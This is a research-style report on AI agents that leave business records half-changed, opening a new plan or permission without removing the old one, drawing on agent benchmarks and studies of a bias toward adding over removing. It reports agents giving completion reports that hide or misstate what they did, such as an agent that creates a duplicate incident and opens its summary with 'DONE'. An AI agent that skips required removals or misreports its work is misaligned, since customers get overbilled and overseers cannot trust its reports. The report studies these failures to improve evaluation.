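# Half-finished state changes in business operations run by AI agents

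## What a half-finished change is

A half-finished change is an update to business records that adds a new arrangement without removing the old one. For example, a customer who switches subscription plans might be billed for both, or an employee who moves to a new role might keep the permissions from the old one. Human staff and ordinary programs make this mistake too, but companies now also give such work to AI agents, which can carry a change through several systems without anyone watching the intermediate steps.

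### How an agent changes business records

An agent of this kind consists of a large language model, the sort of system behind a chatbot, and ordinary software that connects the model to a company's systems. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work in Salesforce (customer records), Zendesk (support tickets) and Slack (staff chat). An employee sends a request, and the agent changes records, writes to customers and posts in channels to fulfil it. In the deployment modelled in the paper, no person reviews those actions beforehand.

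The model acts on these systems only through other software. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, known as a tool call, which might contain the name of a cancellation function and the identifier of a subscription. The surrounding software runs the operation and returns the response to the model, which then either makes another tool call or writes its final answer. The cycle repeats until the model stops making tool calls, either because it has finished its answer or because it has reached an output limit.

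Nothing in that cycle compares the company's records with the request. If a job needs four tool calls and the model makes only three before writing its closing message, the run ends just as it would have after four.

A run's trace is the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and responses. The closing message can differ from the trace. Sadon and colleagues warn that an agent's answer to the employee may not show what the agent did. The customer's bill depends on what the billing records contain, not on the trace or the closing message.

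### A plan change in two halves

A state transition is a change in business records from one valid condition to another. To move a customer from plan A to plan B, for example, an agent has to take an additive step, which creates or activates something (opening B), and a subtractive step, which removes, cancels, revokes or closes what the new state replaces (cancelling A). The transition is half-finished if only some of the required steps take effect.

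The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard through which agents call external tools, makes nearly the same distinction. A tool that changes things can carry a label saying whether its changes are destructive "as opposed to additive". The labels are optional hints, and the default is to treat an unlabelled tool as one that may be destructive. Today the labels are most often used to trigger a confirmation prompt before a risky call.

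A change can stop halfway only where the system allows the old and new states to coexist, as billing and permission systems do. When an agent corrects a phone number, the new value overwrites the old one in the same field, so the change can't be left half-finished.

Take a customer with 20 seats, meaning that 20 people may use the product. All the figures here are fictitious. The customer pays $400 a month for plan A, in advance, on the 15th. On 1 March the customer moves to plan B, which costs $300 a month for the same 20 seats and falls due on the 1st. Of the 28 days that the February payment covered, 14 come after the switch, so the company owes the customer a credit of $200. When the change is complete, six things are true:

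- Plan B is active.
- Plan A is cancelled.
- There are 20 seats on B.
- There are no seats on A.
- The customer has a $200 credit for the unused part of the prepayment.
- The customer's contact details are the same as before.

Suppose that the agent opens B, assigns the seats, posts the credit and stops. All of those steps are additive, and all of them worked. The company now charges the customer $300 on the 1st and $400 on the 15th, a total of $700 a month, though the customer agreed to pay $300. The credit reduces the first bill for B to $100, which is unlikely to prompt a complaint, but it doesn't reduce later bills. If the agent does this to 100 such customers, together they overpay by $40,000 a month until somebody notices.

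A single request to a real billing system can produce this result. In *Change the price of existing subscriptions*, Stripe, a payments company, warns that a request to change a plan must identify the existing item on the subscription. Otherwise, the new price is added to the old one and both stay active. Stripe lists this under "Common mistake", so human programmers presumably make it too. The same request also resets the quantity to 1 unless the caller restates it, which would leave the customer in the example on the right plan but with one seat instead of 20.

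The credit also depends on how the agent makes the switch. According to Stripe's *Update a subscription*, a price change partway through a billing period leads by default to an adjustment on the next invoice. A customer who pays $100 on 1 May and moves to a $200 price on 15 May is billed $250 on 1 June, made up of $200 for the new month and $50 for half a month's difference. A move to a cheaper plan produces a credit instead. But if the agent opened B as a separate subscription, it would not have changed any price, so there would be nothing to adjust.

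Stripe also accepts a single request that deletes the old item and creates the new one, and an agent does well to use such a request where a vendor offers it. Within one database, a transaction gives the same protection, because either all of its operations take effect or none do. But when the subscription, the seats and the credit are in three different products, an agent usually has no transaction that covers all three. Database researchers faced this problem decades before agents did, in the long operations they call sagas.

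A change to access rights can also be left half-finished. Suppose an employee in a finance department moves from paying invoices to approving suppliers. The agent that handles the transfer grants the approval permission but never revokes the payment permission, so the employee can now approve a fake supplier and then pay it. In *Segregation of duties*, New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office recommends separating almost exactly these powers. Its first example is the rule that people who maintain vendor records cannot also process invoices, and it lists fake vendors and fraudulent payments among the risks of ignoring such rules.

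Security standards already treat a job transfer as a change that can involve both removing old access and granting new access. The personnel-transfer control in *SP 800-53*, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, requires an organisation to review whether a transferred employee still needs their current access, and to modify it to fit. The possible actions it lists include closing old accounts and opening new ones. They also include giving people access to official records from their former post, so an agent that removed all the old access could also be wrong.

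The access case may well last longer than the billing case, because a customer who pays twice has a reason to complain, while an employee with an extra permission might never try it or might have a reason to keep quiet.

### What must be present, absent and unchanged

A postcondition is a statement about the records that must be true once the task is finished. The six facts about the plan change are postconditions of three kinds. Three require that something be present, namely an active plan B, its 20 seats and the credit. Two are absence conditions, which require that something be absent, in this case an active plan A and any seats on it. The last is a keep condition, which requires that something stay unchanged, in this case the contact details.

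The employee must have the approval permission and not the payment permission, and any other access the new job still requires must stay unchanged.

If S stands for the records before the change and S′ for the records after it, the goal is

Done(S, S′) = Present(S′) ∧ Absent(S′) ∧ Unchanged(S, S′)

where ∧ means "and". Anyone can test the first two parts on the final records alone. The last part needs a copy of the earlier records for comparison.

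Here is how the plan change fares when the agent takes all the additive steps and never cancels A.

| Condition | Set | A never cancelled | Change complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is active | Present | Holds | Holds |
| B has 20 seats | Present | Holds | Holds |
| $200 credit exists | Present | Holds | Holds |
| A is not active | Absent | **Fails** | Holds |
| A has no seats | Absent | **Fails** | Holds |
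| Contact details are the same | Unchanged | Holds | Holds |

A test that checks only the "present" rows passes the half-finished case, because the two columns differ only in the absence conditions. Checking the contact details as well does not help, since an agent that forgot to cancel A also leaves them unchanged.

Even a careful check can easily leave out conditions on what must not be in the records. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) define a postcondition as a function that returns 1 only if the records "fully and correctly" reflect all the expected effects of an action. They point out that checking only whether a record exists will pass a partial result. Yet both formulas they print list only things that must be there. Their invoice formula requires a row with the right invoice number and amount, and it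 would still be true if there were a second, identical row. They count duplicates with a separate measure.

A stricter approach, final-state grading, compares the whole final database with the one the task should have produced. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business cases that a program grades this way. The comparison covers all three sets at once, so a duplicate record counts as an error, and so does a change to an unrelated object. It works because the benchmark's designers prepared the correct final records in advance. A company handling a live customer request has no such records, so somebody has to write the conditions down.

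A transition can also stop after the agent removes the old item but before it creates the new one. In one task from *ClawForge* (2026), another agent benchmark, the agent must retire an outdated next step and create its replacement, and it fails if it does only one of these. An agent that cancelled A and never opened B would leave 20 people without the product. Even the weakest test in the table would catch this failure because it breaks a presence condition, though the 20 people would probably notice it first.

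### Interruption and omission

A customer can end up with both the old plan and the new one in two ways. In an interruption, a step fails or its response goes missing. In an omission, every call the agent makes succeeds, but the agent never tries to remove the old plan.

An interruption often comes with a signal that the model can react to. If the billing system rejects the cancellation of A, the software around the model can return the error message and flag the call as failed. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude models then work the error into their reply to the user or, if the call was invalid, retry two or three times with corrections.

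A lost response is harder to deal with. Mansoor and colleagues distinguish the response an agent receives from the effect on the server, and they list several ways the two can differ. A request can time out after the server has already cancelled A. The cancellation can go through but not appear when the agent looks a moment later. An operation with several parts can apply only some of them and still return a success code, so an interruption may produce no error. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) adds that when an agent stops and resumes, an outside action may have finished before the agent stored the confirmation, so the agent needs to inspect the actual effect before it retries or repairs anything.

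The software that runs the agent can also drop the remaining steps of a job. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the refund succeeds and the confirmation email then fails. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, kept the refund but could skip the remaining steps without reporting it, in which case the customer would get the money without being notified.

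In an omission, no step fails. The agent opens B, assigns 20 seats, posts the credit, receives three success responses and correctly reports that the customer is now on plan B. *PRISM* (2026), which draws on an evaluation of 35 enterprise agents, includes "Tool Call Skip" among its four main classes of failure. In this class, the agent leaves out a required call, for example by going on to a business step without running the authentication check. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) makes the general point that a successful tool call does not establish that the agent completed the task correctly. In the plan B example, the three success responses are good evidence about B and the credit but no evidence about A.

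The distinction matters because the usual defences need a signal to act on. For example, the protective layer that Mansoor and colleagues built around tool calls checks the records before allowing a retry when a response is ambiguous. This is sensible protection against interruptions, but the layer accepts a response that reports success without checking further. It can also act only on calls that the agent makes, so if the agent never tries to cancel A, the layer has no call to check.

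The customer's records may look the same after an interrupted cancellation as after an omission, with A and B both active. But the trace of an interrupted cancellation contains a call to cancel A that failed, went unanswered or took only partial effect. After an omission there is no such call, and a reviewer who searches the trace for errors will find none.

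## What benchmark traces show about skipped removals

*ClawForge*, from May 2026, is the most direct test of whether agents complete both halves of a change. It has 362 tasks in 17 scenarios, and most begin in a workspace that already holds stale, partial or conflicting records, whereas many agent benchmarks begin each task in a clean workspace. The agent controls a task board, a calendar, email, files and a few other services by typing one command at a time and reading the result, for at most 25 steps. A program then grades the final records and side effects, so an agent can take any route to the right outcome.

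### The Seattle task

One task opens with the complaint that "Something in the Seattle release setup was staged wrong." The agent has to check whether the next step on the task board is stale, replace it, and leave both the next step and a calendar meeting correctly set. When the run starts, the board holds a stale, low-priority item called "Existing Seattle release follow-up". Neither the corrected item nor the meeting exists yet.

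The benchmark's own solution has six commands:

1. List the pending tasks.
2. List the calendar.
3. Show today's calendar.
4. Mark the old task as complete.
5. Add the replacement task, with high priority.
6. Add the meeting.

A run passes only if it achieves what the last three commands do. If the agent skips the removal, the board shows two next steps for the release.

Even here, the test for the removal is loose. *ClawForge* prints the check for a similar task about Paris. That check requires the run to complete at least one task. As printed, it doesn't specify the stale task, so an agent could pass by completing a different one.

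### How seven models did

On replacement tasks like the Seattle one, GPT-5.3-Codex did best, passing 17.4%, and three of the seven models passed none. (Elsewhere the paper gives the best result as "below 17%".) These tasks make up half of a wider category, state repair, in which OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 33.7%.

Every model scored 95% or 100% on duplicate avoidance. In these tasks the existing records are correct, and the agent must add a missing piece or send a summary without duplicating anything. So agents can notice an existing record. But an agent that never removed anything would lose no marks here, so the scores don't show that agents can tell a good record from a stale one.

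The state repair category contains two scenarios, replacement and one other. The published percentages are consistent with 46 tasks in each, so readers can calculate how many each model passed.

| Model | Replacement tasks passed (of 46) | Other repair tasks passed (of 46) | Partial credit, both scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 17 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 24 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 3 | 28 | 0.68 |
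| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8 | 4 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 16 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 26 | 0.50 |

The two columns of passes are very different. This is odd because the paper's example from the other scenario, about a release in Boston, is almost the same as the Seattle task. The agent must retire a stale task, create the correct one, add a meeting and refresh a file. An agent that could not retire old records should fail both kinds of task, yet o3 passed 28 of one kind and 3 of the other.

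So the near-zero replacement scores probably reflect something besides failed removals, possibly requirements that the agent can't see. *ClawForge* contains some of these. In an example about a Singapore release, the agent must switch the workspace to a particular language model that isn't named in the instruction, and no model passed more than 17% of the tasks in that scenario. The Seattle instruction does include replacing the stale step, but it doesn't mention that the meeting is missing. It's unclear whether the replacement checks include any requirement more obscure than that. The other repair tasks, with pass rates from 9% to 61%, are probably a better guide to how much models differ in this kind of work.

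### Near misses

A strict pass requires every check to hold, while partial credit is a weighted average of the checks. On state repair, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 13.0% of tasks but earned 0.6755 in partial credit. Assuming each strict pass scored 1, its 80 failed runs averaged about 0.63. On average, those runs completed most of the required work but left something out, like an agent that sets up plan B and never cancels plan A.

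The paper concludes that many failures are near misses of this sort. This conclusion fits the newer GPT models better than the others. By the same calculation, failed runs scored an average of about 0.29 for the two Claude models and about 0.30 for Kimi-K2.5, so these models often went wrong much earlier.

Partial credit doesn't reveal which step was missing. *ClawForge* describes some runs that retired the stale task but stopped before creating the replacement, and others that created the replacement but left the stale task in place. It gives no count of either, in the main text or the appendices. A run could also do both steps and omit the meeting. In the billing example, a missing replacement leaves the customer with no plan, while a skipped removal makes the customer pay twice, so the missing count matters a good deal. Someone would have to go through the traces of individual runs to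 produce it.

The scores also come from single runs, without confidence intervals. With 46 tasks in a scenario, the gap between 8 passes and 6 means little.

### Creating and deleting, counted separately

*BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from another field, does score deletions separately. It tested six AI models on editing building files, in which architects store walls, doors and rooms. Of the 100 tasks, 15 are creations and 15 are deletions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.1% on creating and 18.9% on deleting, and GPT-5.4 scored 56.0% and 20.0%. But two weaker models did better at deleting than creating, including GPT-5 Mini, which scored 31.2% on creating and 43.3% on deleting. Even if these results carried over to business records, they would not support a general rule that agents are worse at removal.

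Kujat and colleagues trace many of the failures to items that depended on the deleted one. An agent that deletes a door, for example, also has to delete the wall opening that the door filled. Models often removed the main object but left the file inconsistent. An agent that cancels plan A but leaves 20 seats assigned to it makes the same kind of mistake. A reviewer who checks only for a cancellation call would find one and miss the leftover seats.

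Benchmarks built on office software tend to test adding far more often than removing. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box (file storage), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. Of these tasks, 73% involve creating something and 26% involve deleting something. The share with a deletion ranges from 7% in Linear to 53% in Google Calendar. An overall score on such a test therefore depends mostly on creating and updating, so a model could be poor at removals without dropping far in the rankings.

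One of the calendar tasks shows how easily a removal can get lost in a long request. The user wants a new calendar for an astronomy club, write access for a co-organiser, a watch party, a second event at a time when a colleague is free, and a change of venue. The last sentence asks the agent to delete a cancelled event from a different calendar. The grading would catch a missed deletion because it compares the database before and after the run and requires the deletion to appear in the difference. It also fails any run that makes a change the task didn't call for.

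Pysklo and colleagues also had a language model label the errors in 4,032 traces. When a call returned an error and the agent had documentation for the software, the run recovered 54.8% of the time. When the agent never attempted part of the job, no run recovered, with or without documentation. That result partly follows from how the error is defined, because a run that went back and did the missing part would probably not be labeled incomplete. Still, the contrast fits the distinction between interruption and omission.

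### Errors that lean toward inaction

A much larger set of runs contains evidence on which way agents err when they get a record wrong. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) describes Toloka Arena, a private benchmark from Toloka, which builds tests for AI agents. The benchmark has about 1,000 tasks in seven simulated business settings, such as an airline, a bank's HR desk and a manufacturer. Eighteen models attempted them, with a target of five runs per task, for a total of 75,172 graded runs. A program compared the final database from each run with one that a domain expert had prepared, and the run passed only if every graded field matched. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52% of the tasks on all five runs.

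In the failed runs, Toloka found that agents correctly filled in about 93% of "functional" fields (identifiers, amounts, quantities and references) and about 77% of fields that depend on applying a policy, such as status, priority and escalation. So in a failed run, the agent typically moved the right amount of money on the right account but left the record in the wrong state. These figures cover only records the agent created, so they may miss steps it skipped altogether.

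The status field was wrong more often than any other. This matters for removals because business software often retires a record by changing its status to "cancelled" or "closed" instead of deleting it. But the results don't separate failures to cancel from other status errors, such as marking a blocked shipment as picked up.

When an error had a direction, it was usually toward doing less. About 65% of these errors moved a record toward the calmer, more routine value, and the share rose to 74% for fields meant to bring a problem to somebody's attention. All 18 models erred in this direction more often than not, at rates from 54% to 79%. When a task required a customer notification and the agent got that field wrong, 86% of the time it had failed to send the notification.

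The 86% is a share of the errors, not of all required notifications, so agents may still have sent most of them. The high share is not very surprising, since the most obvious way to get a required message wrong is not to send it. The finding also gives only indirect support to the idea that agents skip removals in particular, because sending a message is an additive step. A general tendency toward inaction could leave plan B unopened as easily as it could leave plan A uncancelled.

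The answer key also has a problem. Toloka flagged 187 tasks on which at least 12 models agreed with each other and disagreed with the expert. It reasonably kept them in the results, since models can share a mistake. More than a third of the flagged tasks in the domains with clean grading came from the bank's HR desk. The policy there requires the agent to close a case, but a case can be closed only after the user acknowledges the outcome, and the simulated user doesn't always do so. The benchmark itself therefore caused some of the apparent failures to close a record.

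Without the flagged tasks, GPT-5.5's score at its highest setting rises from 49.2% to 62.7% on the six domains where Toloka made the comparison. The tendency toward inaction falls only from 65% to 62%, so it seems to be a more reliable finding than the pass rates.

De la Gueronniere, who designed the benchmark, has built test environments for several AI laboratories. The article presents its list of errors to laboratories as training targets. Toloka benefits if readers believe that the failures are deep and that public tests miss them. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't check the answer key.

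### Where a half-finished change would be counted

Microsoft and Toloka built ThinkingBox-Bench, the set of 507 business tasks mentioned earlier for its comparison of whole databases. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports results for 12 models, each attempting every task 20 times, for more than 120,000 runs in all. It sorts the failed runs into four categories. One of these, "missing state change", accounts for only 2.5% of failures, but that may not mean agents rarely leave out a step.

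Microsoft defines the category as runs in which the agent looks records up but never attempts the required change. An agent that opens plan B has already made a change, so if it then doesn't close plan A, its run could easily end up in another category, as the plan change from the first section illustrates.

| Category | Share of failed runs | How the plan change could end up there |
|---|---|---|
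| Tool usage | 77.5% | The billing system rejects the cancellation of A, and the agent doesn't recover |
| Wrong state change | 12.1% | The agent opens B successfully but leaves the customer paying for both plans |
| Response quality | 7.9% | The agent opens B and tells the customer too early that everything is done |
| Missing state change | 2.5% | The agent looks up both plans and changes neither |

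Each failed run receives one main category, and none of the four covers only changes that stopped partway, so the share of half-finished changes could be well above 2.5% or below it. Measuring it would require sorting the failures again by which of the required changes took effect. This should be possible because the benchmark stores the final records of each run.

Results varied across repeated attempts at the same task, even though the starting records were identical each time. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models, passed 65.36% of its runs. It passed at least once on 91.12% of the 507 tasks, but it passed all 20 attempts on only 128 of them. A company that sees an agent complete one plan change correctly therefore has little evidence that it will do the same for the next customer.

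### A new record in place of an update

Some runs end with two records for a reason other than a forgotten removal. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, built a simulated company in which 11 agents have separate roles and permissions and must hand work to one another. In one task, an agent had to update an existing IT incident, INC_051, by marking it as in progress, assigning it to a particular user and adding a note.

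The agent searched for the incident with a function that expects an incident number, but gave it the record's identifier, which has a different format. The search found nothing, so the agent concluded that the incident didn't exist. It created a new one, INC_101, and made all the requested changes there, leaving the original incident, INC_051, unchanged. Other agents then updated an HR case, sent an email, scheduled a meeting and linked a help article, all based on the new incident.

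The company now has two incidents for one fault. Anyone who opens the new one will find it in good order, with a status, an owner and working links. The agent mentions the substitution in its final summary, describing INC_101 as "originally requested as INC_051", but only as a passing detail in a message that begins with "DONE".

Yu and colleagues found the same behaviour in several models. They cite two other incidents and two help articles where an agent failed to update the old record and then created a new one. They don't report how often this happened.

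The end state looks like a half-finished replacement, but unlike an omission, this failure leaves a sequence in the trace that a reviewer could look for. The agent's search fails, and the agent then creates the thing it was supposed to find. Deleting the old incident would be the wrong remedy here, because that is the one the company wanted to keep.

### Results for newer models

Most of the models above date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have come out since. Toloka's data is one reason to doubt that upgrading alone solves the problem. Across four pairs of older and newer versions, the newer version reliably solved 1% to 7% of the tasks that the older one had failed on every run. But newer models would also keep failing any task with a faulty answer key, so the disputed tasks may account for some of these failures.

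Two business-software benchmarks include models from later in the year. In October, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran 16 systems on the 555 customer-service and sales tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. Scores ranged from 64.32% to 83.60%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first and Claude Opus 5 close behind. These scores are far higher than those in *ClawForge*, but the tasks are different, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

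The Salesforce team found that finishing the job was harder than avoiding forbidden actions. On tasks with prohibitions, such as not touching another customer's records, the systems respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. These prohibitions resemble keep conditions, which an agent doesn't break by leaving plan A active.

One run in *CRM-Agent-Bench* shows why a test has to check the final records. An agent processed the same $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply to the customer was acceptable, and it had called the right tools in the right order. Only the check on the final records caught the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Grading the reply alone would have raised the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for the four systems on which the team made this comparison.

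The other test is EnterpriseOps-Gym, which the software company ServiceNow developed and the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs on new models. It has 1,117 tasks in eight areas, and a program grades each task by querying the final databases. In July, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), completing 51% of tasks. It passed 79% of the individual checks, but a task counts as completed only if all its checks pass. Across the models, the hardest areas were human resources, at 26%, and IT service management, at 28%. Both matter for the job transfers and access changes described earlier.

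At the start of December, Claude Fable 5 was still first on Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, the *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, at 51.1%. Two Gemini models followed at just over 50%, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra ranked outside the top three. The best result had barely changed in five months, though the leaderboard doesn't separate tasks that involve a removal from those that don't.

Its graders may also miss some removals. In a sample task that Artificial Analysis describes, the agent prepares for an audit by creating a folder, filling it with four documents, sharing it with two auditors and marking two incidents as resolved. The final instruction is to delete an obsolete budget report. The grading checks described cover the incidents, the folder, the number of files in it and the auditors' access, but not the report. Claude Opus 4.8 deleted the report, but an agent that skipped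 only that step would also have passed every check described.

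## Why agents leave the old state in place

None of these benchmarks were designed to explain why an agent skips a removal. At least five causes are plausible. The model may favour adding over removing, the request may not mention the removal, the agent may never look at the existing records, its tools may make removing harder than creating, or the model may avoid destructive actions. Several could apply in the same run. Most of the recent evidence comes from tests on program code, where researchers can identify exactly which lines an agent deleted.

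### A preference for adding

People often add when removing would work as well or better. Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) tested this in a series of experiments in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that 1,585 participants tried puzzles and problems that they could solve either way. In one, 94 people had to make a pattern of shaded squares symmetrical, and 73 added squares, 18 removed squares and 3 kept the same number.

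A Lego experiment helps show what those figures can't, which is whether people dislike removing things or just don't think of it. The researchers asked 197 people on a university quad to steady a roof that rested on a single block on top of a wide pillar. Each piece a participant added cost them 10 cents. The cheapest solution was to take the block out and rest the roof on the pillar, and 40 of 98 people did so. The researchers also told the other 99 that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them took the block out.

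In the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, Adams explains that the extra sentence only reminded people of a rule that both groups knew when quizzed. The reminder raised the share who removed something from 41% to 61%, so many people had probably overlooked removal rather than rejected it.

Language models learn from human writing and could have picked up the same habit. Two studies from 2024 looked for it in models that are now well out of date. In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) asked models how to make a five-brick tower and a four-brick tower the same height with the fewest pieces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of its valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time. When asked to improve their own summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened them in 98% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 59%, while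 Mistral 7B usually made them longer.

Their sandwich experiment is closer to a plan change because one item plainly doesn't belong, whereas either answer is correct with the towers. The models were given a list of ingredients for a ham and cheese sandwich that also included banana, chocolate or pineapple, and were asked how they would change the recipe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B removed the odd ingredient every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo removed it at least 99% of the time, though it often added something else. But the models were given the whole list, whereas an agent sees plan A only if it looks up the customer's plans.

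*Influence of Solution Efficiency and Valence of Instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) compared 588 people with 680 runs of GPT-4 on similar puzzles. GPT-4 added something rather than removing something in 71% of cases, and people did so in 57%. When removal was the quicker solution, people added less often but GPT-4 added more often. However, GPT-4 got most of the tasks wrong, including nearly all of the symmetry puzzles, so its choices may be weak evidence of how a model handles a job it can do.

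Tests on newer models have used coding tasks. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares bug fixes by five coding agents, including ones built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with human developers' fixes. On the 197 bugs that all five agents fixed, the agents kept an average of 28% to 35% of the code that the developers had deleted. In 29% of all successful fixes, the agent kept the old code and added a condition to bypass it.

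A fix that keeps the old code can still be valid, so these figures are not error counts. To test deletion on its own, the researchers assembled 200 tasks that required only deleting code. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79% of them. For ten of the models, most failures left behind some code that should have been deleted.

The habit also seems to depend on training. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a small model twice, adding deletion examples to the data the second time. The added examples made up only 0.7% of the data, but the share of tasks with leftover code fell from 80.4% to 66.5%. About half of that drop came from correct edits. In most of the other cases, the model deleted too much instead.

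There is evidence against a general tendency to add things. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs and found that, on one widely used set of bugs, 11 of 18 models added less unneeded code than the developers did. The study counts unneeded code that agents wrote, not old code they failed to remove, so it doesn't contradict Ebrahimi and colleagues. But a model with a general tendency to add things should do badly on both measures.

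If a preference for adding explains half-finished changes, agents should skip removals more often than equally difficult additions. If agents forgot to open B as often as they forgot to cancel A across a set of plan changes, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

### Requests that leave the removal unsaid

"Move her to plan B" names the new plan and only implies that the old one ends. A billing clerk would understand this. A model would probably also answer correctly if asked what should happen to plan A, but nothing in the request prompts it to consider this.

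The best evidence that wording matters comes from *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restored old code that developers had deleted from current software projects, which caused some of the projects' tests to fail. The agent had to find and remove that code. On 40 of these tasks, the researchers compared an explicit request for a clean-up with a general request to repair the software, keeping everything else the same.

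| Model | Old code removed when the request was to clean up | Old code removed when the request was to repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% |

All three models removed at most about half as much old code when the instruction didn't mention it. Their scores for getting the software working again changed much less, by −6.3 to +4.9 points. This looks a lot like the plan change, where the new arrangement works but the old one is still there.

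Stronger wording may not help once a request already mentions the removal. Ebrahimi and colleagues took requests that already asked for a deletion and added an explicit instruction to delete the code and not work around it. Success rates moved by no more than 2.5 points in either direction. The important thing is probably whether the request mentions the removal at all, as the reminder in the Lego experiment did.

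When Uhler and colleagues asked GPT-4 to "improve" a summary instead of "edit" it, the share of revisions that were longer rose from 76% to 96%. The same change in wording had no clear effect on people.

The wording of the request can't explain every failure. The Seattle task in *ClawForge* explicitly asks for the replacement, and every model still did badly on tasks of that kind. If agents told to "Open plan B and cancel her old plan" left as many old plans active as agents told to "Move her to plan B", that would be strong evidence against the wording explanation.

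### Not looking first

An agent can open plan B without finding out that the customer has plan A. It needs only the names of the customer and the new plan, and the request may include both.

*ClawForge* reports its widest gap between models on tasks where somebody has left a job partly done. Kimi-K2.5 passed 17% of these tasks, the four OpenAI models passed between 33% and 47%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 87% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90%. The paper attributes the gap largely to whether a model inspects the existing records before it acts. In the paper's example, a New York release already has a next step on the task board and a meeting on the calendar. The agent must check both, write a missing handoff file, email a summary to a manager and change nothing else. It fails if it creates a second next step or a second meeting.

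The paper didn't test this by making some agents look first. As it describes the checks, an agent could pass without looking at anything if it wrote the file, sent the email and created nothing else. So the scores may reflect restraint as much as inspection. The failure it describes is also different, since these agents duplicated records they should have kept.

Inspecting the records is not enough by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% of the interrupted tasks but only 2% of the replacement tasks. If it passed the interrupted tasks because it inspected the records, it should have had a good chance of spotting the stale items in the replacement tasks too.

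Coding agents have a similar problem when they inherit unfinished work. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested agents that took over from another agent. Every one of them inspected the earlier changes, but they tended to treat those changes, rather than the original request, as the definition of what remained to be done. On one group of tests, agents passed 72.8% to 88.4% when they started from scratch but only 14.4% to 47.7% when they inherited the unfinished work. For three of the models, runs that kept more of the inherited work than usual succeeded 14 to 23 percentage points less often. An agent could likewise treat plan A as part of the customer's account rather than something to remove. It might also assume that an automatic rule will cancel A once B is open.

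Telling an agent to check first can even make it stop too soon. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed, and the agents tended to change the code anyway. Telling them to reproduce the bug first reduced the problem, but agents told to do this also left partly fixed bugs alone. A billing agent would make the same mistake if it checked the account, saw B active and concluded that the switch had already happened.

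Checking the traces of failed runs could resolve much of this question. If most runs that leave plan A active include a call that returned plan A's record, the main cause can't be that agents fail to look it up.

### Tools that make removal harder

Suppose an agent can open plan B with one tool call. To cancel plan A, it may have to list the customer's subscriptions, choose the right one and pass its identifier to a cancellation tool. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will open plan B 95% of the time but complete the three-step cancellation only about 86% of the time. Removals would then fail more often even if the model had no bias toward adding over removing.

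Many systems also require special permission or confirmation before deleting anything, and in an unattended run nobody may be there to confirm. But a refused cancellation is an interruption, so it can't explain a run in which the agent never tried to cancel, unless the agent already knew it would need approval.

No published experiment appears to have varied the tools of a business system in this way. The nearest evidence comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who gave five models progressively more help with their deletion tasks. Telling the models the general area of the code raised success by at most 7 points. Giving them the exact lines to delete, which is roughly like giving them plan A's identifier, raised it by 6.5 to 31.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 then succeeded on 97.7% of the tasks it attempted. Less precise help did little for some models in *RepoClean*. With a list of the files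 that contained old code, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 15% to 27.5%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 20% to 17.5%.

The Seattle task is evidence against this explanation, because pass rates were very low even though retiring the stale item and adding its replacement take one command each. To test the explanation on billing, a company could give its agent a tool that cancels a plan by customer name and plan name. If the agent still left as many old plans active, the extra steps would not be the cause.

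### Caution about destructive actions

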